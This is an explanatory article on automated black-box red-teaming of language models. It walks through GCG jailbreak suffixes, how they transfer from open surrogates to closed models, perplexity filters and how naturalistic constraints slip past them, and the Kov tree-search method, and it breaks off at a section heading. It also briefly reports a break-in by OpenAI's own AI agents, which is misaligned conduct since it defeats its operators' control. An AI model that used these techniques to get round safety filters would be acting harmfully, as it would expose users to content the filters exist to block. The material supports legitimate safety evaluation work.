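# Black-box adversarial testing of language models with sequential search and naturalistic constraints

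## Testing a language model from the outside

Adversarial testing of a language model is the search for inputs that make the model fail, whereas an ordinary test measures how the model does on a fixed set of questions. A failure can be a dangerous answer to a request that the model should refuse, abuse aimed at a user, or any other output that the developer has ruled out. Developers run adversarial tests on their own models, often under the name "red teaming". Outside organisations run them too, but they can usually only send the model text and read its replies.

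Much of this testing is now automated. A program proposes an input, the target model (the language model under test) replies, a scoring rule grades the reply, and the program uses the grade to choose its next input. The methods differ mainly in how the program chooses the next input and in whether inputs must look like something a person might write.

### Before release and after

Testing a language model before release gives its developer a chance to act on failures before people use it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators without early access cannot detect a dangerous capability until the model is on sale. *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2025, requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks to conduct and document adversarial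 testing. Under *Recital 114*, providers should do this testing particularly before a model's first release, may use internal or independent testers, and should keep assessing risks throughout the model's life.

Testing is worth continuing after release because the developer may have changed the model since the evaluators saw it, and because the public product has filters and standing instructions that an early test version may lack. Early tests are also short. The EU's code of practice for these models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong. A search that needs fewer queries is therefore useful.

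### What the tester can see

With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's parameters (the trained numbers inside it), gradients or internal activations. With white-box access, the tester can also read the parameters and compute gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the output. Grey-box access falls between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques each level permits, and the table condenses that list.

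| Access | What the tester sees | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen inputs | Fixed test sets, hand-written inputs, search without gradients, inputs carried over from another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each reply | Search guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Parameters, activations, gradients | Search guided by gradients, study of the model's internals, further training |

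The line between the top two rows is unclear because some interfaces return probabilities along with the text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats this as a richer form of query access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as grey-box. The difference matters because a method that needs probabilities fails on any service that returns only text.

A tester without white-box access to a closed target can search an open model instead, called a surrogate, hoping that the results carry over to the target. In *Kov*, Moss (2024) used gradients from Vicuna-7b, a small open model, to propose inputs and then scored OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 on them. This transfer is not guaranteed. Moss lists the assumption of direct transfer among the limitations of earlier methods, so he feeds the target's replies back into the search.

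Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone reveal too little for a rigorous audit. Testers cannot cover the space of possible inputs, so they rely on rules of thumb to choose which ones to try, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss. Testers also cannot separate the parts of the system, so they cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have, because queries are easy to repeat, the same test still runs after the developer changes the model's architecture, and the results reflect how the system would behave in use. These positions are compatible, because queries can reveal real failures even though finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

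Outsiders still usually test language models with black-box access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations test versions of a model through an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch, though the US and UK governments' testing institutes have had deeper access. During 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where it could see internal systems that no API exposes. But when METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in by the company's own AI agents, they could not query the model involved.

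### Tokens, suffixes and judges

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, written

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens already in place. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "so long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and asks the model again. Once "all" is in place, the probability of "the" jumps to 0.77.

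Adversarial testing works because every token in the context shifts the probabilities of what follows, including the probability that a reply opens with a refusal. An adversarial suffix is text appended to a request to change how the model responds. Even a short suffix has an enormous number of possible forms. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $6.6 \times 10^{35}$ suffixes of eight tokens. Other methods rewrite the whole request or spread the test over several messages.

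A search produces too many replies for people to read, so a judge, which is a classifier or language model, scores whether each one counts as a failure. Judges can return either a yes or no or a grade. A grade is more useful to a search because it can show that one unsuccessful input came closer to causing a failure than another. Moss, for example, averaged eleven category scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, each between 0 and 1.

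The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge records a failure:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{requests with a recorded failure}}{\text{requests tested}}$$

If a tester tries 50 requests and the judge records a failure on 20 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%. ASR@k allows k attempts per request and counts the request if the judge records a failure on any of them, so ASR@10 cannot be lower than the rate on the first attempt alone for the same method and requests. Researchers disagree about how comparable these rates are between papers, because they depend on the judge and the choice of requests.

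### Perplexity and natural text

A program that can choose any tokens often settles on strings that no person would type. A naturalistic constraint is a penalty, reward or rule that keeps test inputs close to ordinary language. Moss justifies the constraint on grounds of interpretability, since a person can read the input and form some idea of why it worked. Another reason is that a developer with limited time may care more about failures that ordinary users could run into.

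To enforce the constraint a program needs a number for how ordinary a text is, and the common choice is perplexity. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and equals the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a harmless sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The average is 1.04, and the exponential of 1.04 is 2.83. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is also 2.83. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step.

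Replacing the last token with an odd one that has a probability of 0.001 raises the average to 2.42 and the perplexity to 11.2, about four times as high as before. Many methods use the average itself, called the log-perplexity. Small differences on that scale are larger than they look, because adding 1 multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* notes that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models use identical vocabularies, so a figure means little without the name of the model that produced it. An example in the chapter also shows why perplexity is only a stand-in for natural language. A model that gives three colours equal probability assigns the text "red red red red blue" a perplexity of 3, while a model that gives "red" a high probability assigns it 1.89. The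 second figure is very low, even though the text is not a sentence. A search that rewards low perplexity therefore finds predictable text, which usually, but not always, reads more like ordinary writing.

### Testing as a chain of decisions

Several of the methods build their inputs step by step, and their authors describe the process as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has five parts:

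- a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function $R$, which scores each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

Solving an MDP means finding a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \ldots$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step counts for 0.81.

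In adversarial testing, the state is the text so far, either the request with its current suffix or the conversation. An action is an edit to that text or a new message, and the reward is the judge's score for the target's reply. The transition to the next state is certain when the action edits a suffix, but it may be random when the action is a new message, because the target may sample its reply. The tester has no formula for the probabilities of different replies but does not need one, because it can send the message and treat the reply as one sample. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, which holds in testing as long as the state includes everything the target model reads.

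*Adaptive Stress Testing* used this framing before it was applied to language models. It searched for the most likely path to failure in simulated systems subject to random disturbances, without knowledge of the systems' internals. The Stanford AI Lab, in an overview of this kind of black-box testing, notes that finding a whole sequence of disturbances that ends in failure is much harder than finding a single one. The overview also distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A naturalistic constraint moves a language-model test from the first of these aims towards the second.

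### Greedy, beam and tree search

Suppose the judge scores an input at 0.10 and two edits are available. Edit A raises the score to 0.30, but no further edits raise it above 0.35. Edit B lowers the score to 0.05, but one follow-up edit then raises it to 0.80.

Greedy search takes whichever next step scores best and never goes back. Here it picks A and finishes at 0.35. It takes little compute and is often good enough. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known suffix method, works this way, changing one token at a time. Greedy search can get stuck at a local optimum, where changing any one thing lowers the score but some combination of changes would raise it.

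Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial candidates at each step and extends all of them. With room for two, it would keep both A and B and reach 0.80. But it still ranks candidates by their current scores, so if there were 20 possible edits rather than two, it would probably rank B near the bottom and drop it before trying its follow-up.

Tree search records the branches it has tried and can return to any of them. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible action sequences and divides its effort between promising and little-tried branches. It would visit B occasionally and, once a visit returned 0.80, would visit B more often. However, it also uses queries on branches that turn out to be unproductive.

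With 20 possible edits at each of five steps, greedy search scores 100 candidates, beam search with a beam of four scores 340, and trying every sequence would require scoring 3.2 million final texts. Tree search can stop at any query budget the tester sets, but with a small budget it may barely get past the first step or two. All three methods also depend heavily on the judge. If it scores every refusal as exactly zero, greedy and beam search have no basis for choosing among refused candidates, and tree search has only its preference for untried branches to guide it.

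The published cases bear on two questions. The first is whether planning ahead finds failures that greedy search misses. A fair comparison gives both methods equal budgets, because a greedy search that restarts from many different points also explores and may do as well. The second is how requiring natural text affects the scores a search reaches. The requirement cannot raise the best available score, because it only removes candidates. But no practical search finds the best of $10^{35}$ candidates, so only experiments can determine the effect in practice.

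## Greedy search, one token at a time

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the baseline for later suffix methods, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG needs gradients, so it can attack a closed model only through a surrogate. The models in the original tests are now several generations old, and the attack success rates reported for them are of historical interest.

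### Forerunners

GCG adapts the search in *AutoPrompt*, which Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built to find out what a language model had learned in training. They added a few "trigger" tokens and a blank to film reviews, then searched for triggers that led the model to fill the blank with a word matching the reviewer's opinion. The search used gradients to shortlist replacements for one trigger token, tried each one on the model and kept the best. With these triggers, the model RoBERTa classified 91% of test reviews correctly without further training. The best triggers for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", so this kind of search produced incoherent text even when nobody was trying to make the model fail.

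Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) turned the idea towards auditing in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. Their method, ARCA, looks for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together:

$$\max_{x,\,o} \ \phi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o$$

Here $f(x)$ is the text the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token, and $\phi$ scores the behaviour the auditor is looking for, such as a French prompt with an English output. ARCA updates one token of the prompt or output at a time. An auditor can add a perplexity term to $\phi$ to favour ordinary text, which is an early example of a naturalistic constraint.

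ARCA did much worse on a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used it to choose tokens placed after a user's question. It made GPT-2, an older model with no such training, produce a chosen toxic phrase 84% of the time, but succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna, the chat model. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, the researchers tested existing methods on cases where they knew from brute force that a successful input existed. The methods still failed to find it, so the low rate on Vicuna was poor evidence that the model was safe.

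### What GCG minimises

GCG does not score the whole reply. The tester chooses an opening in which the model agrees to the request, and the search minimises the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ stands for the $H$ tokens of the chosen opening. Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04, so the loss is 3.2. A suffix that raised the first probability to 0.6 would bring the loss down to 1.4.

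The reasoning is that a model that has begun to agree usually continues. The loss can also guide the search while the model is still refusing, because it changes with even a small rise in the probability of agreement.

However, a reply can open with agreement and then contain nothing harmful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) re-tested GCG on open models of several sizes and found that judging replies by their openings substantially overstated success compared with having GPT-4o judge their meaning.

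### One step of the search

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a suffix of eight tokens has about 240,000 possible single-token replacements. Running the model on all of them at every step would take too long, so GCG uses gradients to narrow the choice. Each step has four parts:

1. From the gradient, estimate how much each possible replacement would change the loss, and shortlist the most promising tokens for each position.
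2. Draw a batch of candidates at random. Each candidate changes one random position to a random token from that position's shortlist.
3. Run the model on every candidate to get its actual loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

The third part is necessary because swapping one token for another is a much bigger change than a gradient can reliably predict.

GCG draws each batch at random and then chooses from it greedily, so two runs can end in different suffixes. Zou and colleagues relied on this to get two suffixes from two random seeds. Runs can also differ a lot in quality. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimised three suffixes on a pair of Llama 2 chat models for *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, and two of the three failed to get a single harmful reply from those same models. One failed run is therefore weak evidence about whether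 a model can resist the method.

GCG's main change from AutoPrompt is to draw each step's candidate replacements from all positions, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position first and tests replacements only there. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce an exact harmful string in 57% of cases, against 3% for AutoPrompt. On Vicuna-7B the figures were 88% and 25%. The gap was much smaller under a looser criterion, which counted any attempt to carry out a harmful request as a success. GCG then scored 56% against AutoPrompt's 45% on Llama 2, and 99% against 95% on Vicuna.

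### Where single replacements stall

In this example, the suffix has two positions, with two possible tokens for each. The search starts with tokens A and C, and the table gives the loss for every combination.

| | Second token C | Second token D |
|---|---|---|
| **First token A** | 5 | 6 |
| **First token B** | 6 | 2 |

Suppose a suffix has a loss of 5. Changing either of two tokens alone raises the loss to 6, but changing both lowers it to 2. A search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at 5, which is a local minimum. Trying every pair of changes would find the lower loss here, but an eight-token suffix with a 30,000-token vocabulary has about 25 billion such pairs.

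GCG would not stall in this way, because it compares the candidates in a batch with each other and not with the current suffix. It moves to the best candidate even if that raises the loss. In the table, the loss would rise to 6 and could then fall to 2 on the next step. This escape is less likely with a full vocabulary, because GCG would choose each step from many more candidates by their current loss alone. Moss cites the risk of local minima as a reason for making Kov look several replacements ahead.

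*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also tested a version of GCG meant to escape local minima. This version uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate at random and does so less often as the run goes on. In preliminary results, it searched more varied suffixes and had a competitive success rate when replies were judged by their openings. It had little advantage under the stricter judge, which suggests that a search can get better at lowering the loss without finding many more real failures.

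### From open models to closed ones

Zou and colleagues added up the loss over 25 requests and two or more open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families to get a suffix that worked on many requests. They then appended the suffix to 388 new requests and sent these to closed models. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Closed model | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
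|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's most striking figures come from the last column, which reports a form of ASR@k with one attempt per suffix. PaLM 2 had even more chances to fail, because the testers sampled eight replies to each input and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, so its row can't be compared directly with the others.

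The surrogate model Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which Zou and colleagues suggest may partly explain why the attack transferred to OpenAI's models. They also saw signs that the search was overfitting to the surrogates. During the run on four open models, the success rate on closed models rose for the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models did not get worse.

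Meade and colleagues tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. Suffixes from the original surrogates gave no average increase in success rate over the plain requests on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had had safety training based on preferences between replies. Transfer was unreliable even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, and Moss found that GCG failed completely on a later version of GPT-4. The original result was real, but it depended heavily on which surrogate and target the testers paired.

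### Noise and perplexity filters

GCG's loss does not reward readable text. Only a tiny share of possible suffixes are ordinary phrases, so a search that ignores readability will nearly always end on text that isn't one. Zou and colleagues noticed fragments that made some sense, but most of a typical suffix looks like noise.

This makes the suffixes easy to detect. A perplexity filter flags any input whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two versions in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One averages over the whole input. The other checks short windows of text, since a long ordinary request can hide a short run of odd tokens in the average. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests without suffixes, so all of those requests passed. This was intended, because the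 filter is designed to detect strange text, and other safeguards are meant to handle harmful content.

Across five open models, the windowed filter caught every GCG suffix. The whole-text filter caught all of them on four models and missed 1% on the fifth. But both filters also flagged ordinary instructions from a standard test set. The whole-text filter flagged 6.3% of them on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rates varied with the model that computed the perplexity, from 2.7% to 11.1% for the whole-text filter. Jain and colleagues round this to one legitimate query in ten and call it untenable for a filter that rejects whatever it flags. They think a filter could still be useful for sending suspicious inputs to another check.

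The error rate looks worse given how rare adversarial inputs are. If one input in 1,000 carried a noisy suffix, a filter that caught it and flagged 6.3% of the rest would raise 64 alarms, 63 of them false.

Small oddities are enough to trigger a perplexity filter. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on protecting Google's models from instructions hidden in the material they read.

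Published results differ on whether a search can satisfy such a filter and still succeed. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss. As they increased the penalty's weight, the success rate fell below that of requests with no suffix. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that this result created "a false sense of security". Their filter also stopped unmodified GCG, but when the search took the filter into account, its average success rate over ten models fell only from 28% to 24%.

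Differences in how strict the filters were probably explain part of the disagreement. Boreiko and colleagues set their filter to pass 99.9% of ordinary text, while the earlier filters passed between 91% and 94% on average. Boreiko and colleagues also computed perplexity from counts of word pairs instead of with a neural model. Text that passes their looser filter can still be unreadable, so the loss of four points does not show that requiring readable suffixes would cause an equally small loss.

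In the Gemini tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a beam search that produced unreadable text but poorly against a method that produced readable text. This is a practical reason for testers to use naturalistic constraints. A tester who uses a noisy suffix may find a weakness that users couldn't reach because a filter would block the suffix, while a readable input that causes a failure is likely to get past the same filter.

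### What better search gained in earlier work

Researchers had compared search methods for text before anyone applied them to chat models. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo, Morris and colleagues tried to make text classifiers give wrong answers by replacing words with near-synonyms. The classifiers judged whether a review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. The searches had black-box access that included the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer.

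The benchmark changed the search algorithm while keeping the search space fixed. The search space is a source of replacement words and a set of rules that preserve grammar and meaning. The table shows the results for BERT, a widely used model at the time, on Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries per success.

| Search | Word vectors | HowNet dictionary | WordNet dictionary |
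|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Beam search gained two to four points over greedy search but used five to seven times as many queries. Particle swarm search, which keeps a population of texts and mixes each one with the best found so far, gained up to 12 points but used around 20 times as many queries as greedy search. Changing the source of replacement words made a difference of up to 54 points. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm has a "modest impact" on success. They add that many papers had introduced a new algorithm and a looser search space together, so nobody could tell which had produced the improvement.

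Success rates may not reflect all the benefits of a better search. On texts where every method succeeded, beam search changed the smallest share of words, and fewer changes generally meant a smaller rise in perplexity. For a tester who wants natural inputs, changing fewer words could justify extra queries even if the success rate barely changes.

These results may not carry over to suffixes. Yoo and colleagues suggest that their problem was close to "submodular", meaning that each change helps less as other changes accumulate. Greedy search tends to do well on such problems. In the two-token table above, by contrast, each change is harmful alone but valuable with the other. Planning ahead is worth the extra computation only if such combinations are common among suffixes, which a benchmark of synonyms can't establish. GCG's lead over AutoPrompt shows that better algorithms could still improve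 suffix search a lot in 2023, but GCG improved on AutoPrompt by considering more positions at each step, not by looking further ahead.

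## Kov, a tree search over suffixes

Moss built Kov to address three weaknesses in GCG and similar methods. Replacing one token at a time can leave a search in a local minimum, so Kov uses a tree search to look several replacements ahead. The suffixes these methods produce look unnatural, so Kov adds a perplexity term to the loss to favour more likely text. A suffix found on an open model may not work on a closed one, so Kov uses the closed target's replies to guide its choice of suffix. Moss tested Kov on only five requests, and his main comparison changed all three components at once.

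### A loss with a perplexity term

GCG minimises the negative log-probability of an opening in which the model agrees to the request. Moss adds the log-perplexity of the input to this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = \underbrace{-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})}_{\text{opening term}} + \lambda \, \underbrace{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})}}_{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

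As before, $x_{1:n}$ is the input with its suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the chosen opening of $H$ tokens. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no text before it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the loss favors ordinary wording, and with $\lambda = 0$ the loss is the same as GCG's. Moss calls GCG with this loss naturalistic GCG, or NGCG. He notes that it is similar to ARCA, which also balances the two aims.

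Suppose one suffix gives an opening term of 1.4 and a log-perplexity of 9, while another gives 2.0 and 6. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the search keeps the first suffix. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 5.9 and 5.0, so it keeps the second, which is more ordinary. The loss doesn't require a suffix to be readable, so a very strange one can still win if it makes the opening likely enough.

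The perplexity term is also weak because it averages over the whole input. The request comes first and never changes, so its tokens only add a constant. If the request has 12 tokens and the suffix has eight, the average has 19 terms, and only eight of them depend on the suffix. Making one suffix token less surprising by 1.9 lowers the log-perplexity by 0.1. For a given $\lambda$, the constraint is therefore looser on long requests than on short ones.

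### One search inside another

Kov solves two MDPs, one nested in the other. The inner search runs entirely on the surrogate. Its state is the request with the current suffix, and an action is a new suffix produced by a single NGCG step, which replaces one token. NGCG draws its candidates at random, so two steps from the same state can produce different suffixes, and these become the branches of the tree. Moss calls this inner search NGCG-TS, where TS stands for "tree search".

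The outer search adds queries to the closed target model. Each action in this search is a suffix that a complete inner search produces. Kov appends the suffix to the request, sends the combined prompt to the target and scores the reply.

| | Inner search, on the surrogate | Outer search, on the closed target |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | Request and suffix | Request, suffix and the target's reply |
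| **Action** | Suffix from one NGCG step | Suffix from a whole inner search |
| **Transition** | New suffix replaces the old one | New suffix replaces the old one and the target replies |
| **Reward** | Negative of the loss | Average moderation score of the reply |
| **Result** | Action from the root with the best average value | Suffix whose reply scored highest |

The perplexity term appears only in the inner search. The outer search ranks suffixes only by how harmful the replies are, so it does not favor more readable suffixes. Adaptive stress testing, by contrast, includes the likelihood of a failure in the reward.

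Nesting the searches saves target queries but uses a lot of computation on the surrogate, so a count of target queries alone understates how much computation the method needs. As an illustration, if the outer search tried ten suffixes, and each came from an inner search of 50 NGCG steps with 100 candidates per step, the surrogate would have to score 50,000 inputs.

Both searches score a path by its discounted total reward, so they can choose a step that looks bad at first. In the earlier example, edit A scored 0.30 and led to at most 0.35, while edit B scored 0.05 and led to 0.80. With a discount factor of 0.9, the path through A is worth at most $0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.35 = 0.615$ and the path through B is worth $0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.80 = 0.77$. A tree search that has explored both will favour B, which greedy search would have rejected.

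However, a tester needs only one good suffix, and the total also counts every weaker suffix along the way. If B's follow-up reached only 0.60, the path through B would be worth 0.59, and the path through A would look better even though it ended at 0.35. Kov reduces this problem by returning the highest-scoring suffix it has tried, regardless of the path's value. MCTS normally returns the first action with the best average, because a game player has to commit to a next move.

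### How the tree grows

Each round of MCTS walks down the tree from the root, usually adds one new state, estimates that state's value and passes the result back up.

On the way down, the search has to choose between branches that have scored well and branches it has barely tried. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced a rule for this choice called UCT. It treats each state as a row of gambling machines with unknown payouts, where every pull spent on learning about one machine is a pull not spent on the machine that currently looks best. The version that Moss prints selects the action $a$ with the largest value of

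$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has taken that action there. The square root is a bonus for neglected branches, and the exploration constant $c$ sets its size.

Take a state with ten visits and three branches, and let $c$ be 0.5.

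| Branch | Average score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.68 |

The search goes to the third branch, which has the worst average, because a single visit is poor evidence that the branch is bad.

The original UCT rule has the natural logarithm of $N(s)$ under the square root instead of $N(s)$. The totals would then be 0.61, 0.69 and 0.86, and the search would still choose the third branch. Over a long run, if the three averages stayed the same, the original rule would send an ever larger share of visits to the first branch. The printed rule would settle at about 40%, 35% and 25% of visits, with the 25% going to the worst branch. The difference hardly matters in a search with ten target queries.

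Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that under their rule the probability of choosing a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. This guarantee is of little use with only ten queries. In their tests on artificial games, the number of rounds UCT needed grew roughly as $B^{D/2}$, where $B$ is the number of moves available at each turn and $D$ is the number of turns. With eight moves and eight turns, $B^{D/2}$ is about 4,000.

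The selection rule can only compare existing branches, and a suffix has too many possible replacements to list. Kov therefore uses progressive widening, which gives a state more branches as its visits increase. The search adds a branch whenever the number of branches is at most $kN(s)^{\alpha}$, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a state would have five branches after 16 visits and 11 after 100. A new branch has no visits, so its bonus is infinite and the search tries it immediately.

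An earlier testing paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), also combined MCTS with progressive widening, to look for likely failures in aviation software before deployment. How much an MCTS method explores depends heavily on its constants. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that searches for scientific hypotheses, treats several simpler methods as special cases of MCTS. With an exploration constant of zero its search is greedy, and with at most one branch per state it follows a single line.

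After adding a state, the search must estimate the value of what could follow. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which applies MCTS to conversations with models that read both text and images, continues each conversation for a few more turns and uses the last score. Doing this on a closed target takes extra queries, so Kov estimates the future value with the surrogate. Moss does not specify whether the estimate is a loss or a score for the surrogate's own reply. The two would have very different effects, because a loss can be much larger than 1 in magnitude, while the moderation score it would be added to lies between 0 and 1.

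The last step is backup. The search adds the discounted estimate to the reward it has just received, then uses the result to update the average for each action on the path:

$$q = r + \gamma v', \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{q - Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $v'$ is the value of what follows, and $N(s,a)$ includes the latest visit. Suppose the visit to the third branch in the table gives a reward of 0.20 and a future value of 0.50. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65$. The branch now has two visits, and its average rises from 0.10 to 0.375, the highest of the three.

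Kov stores the target's reply when it first tries a suffix and reuses that reply on later visits to the branch. This saves queries, but the target may sample its replies, so one unusually harmful reply can inflate a branch's score. Picking the highest of ten scores makes the choice more likely to depend on such a reply. Moss's final test guards against this by drawing fresh replies.

UCT may also be a poor match for the task. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that it is unlikely to be the best choice for online sequential decisions, where an agent deliberates about its current state before it acts. One reason for doubt in adversarial testing is that UCT is based on a gambling problem in which the payout from every pull counts, whereas a tester can ignore nine poor suffixes if the tenth reveals a failure.

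### Five requests and ten queries

Moss took five requests from AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They concern weapons, dangerous behaviour, hate speech and disinformation. Vicuna-7b was the surrogate and GPT-3.5 was the target. Kov searched for a separate eight-token suffix for each request and queried the target ten times during the search. Moss then sampled ten replies to each request with the best suffix from each method.

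Kov succeeded on all five requests and GCG on four, while three of the requests succeeded without any suffix. Every method failed on GPT-4. Moss also sent the suffixes to Vicuna-7b and a smaller open model, FastChat-T5, and reports that replies to Kov's suffixes had higher average moderation scores than replies to GCG's.

Five requests are too few to rank the methods. Kov did better than GCG on one request and better than the bare requests on two. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce the first result half the time and the second a quarter of the time. Kov's perfect score is also weak evidence of a high success rate, because a method that succeeded on 55% of requests would get five out of five about one time in 20. Moss calls the study preliminary.

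GPT-3.5 failed on 60% of the bare requests in Moss's test, a surprisingly high rate given that Zou and colleagues recorded failures on only 1.8%. The two tests used different versions of the model and counted failures differently, and Moss's five requests may have been unusually easy. The model had already failed on most of them before any search began, so a suffix could show a benefit on only two.

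Part of the gap may come from sampling ten replies per request. Moss does not state how many had to be harmful for a request to count as a success. If one was enough, the figures are a form of ASR@10, which can be high even when the model nearly always refuses. A model that gave a harmful answer 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten replies.

The failure on GPT-4 shows only that the suffixes Moss found with feedback from GPT-3.5 did not transfer. Kov never searched against GPT-4 directly, so we don't know whether it would have found other suffixes that worked. Moss gives reasons to think that GPT-4 had become harder to attack with suffixes. Zou and colleagues had tested a March 2023 version that OpenAI had since deprecated, and the company had kept updating the model. Moss suggests that further safety training, or content moderation built into the model, could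 explain the failure.

### Three changes at once

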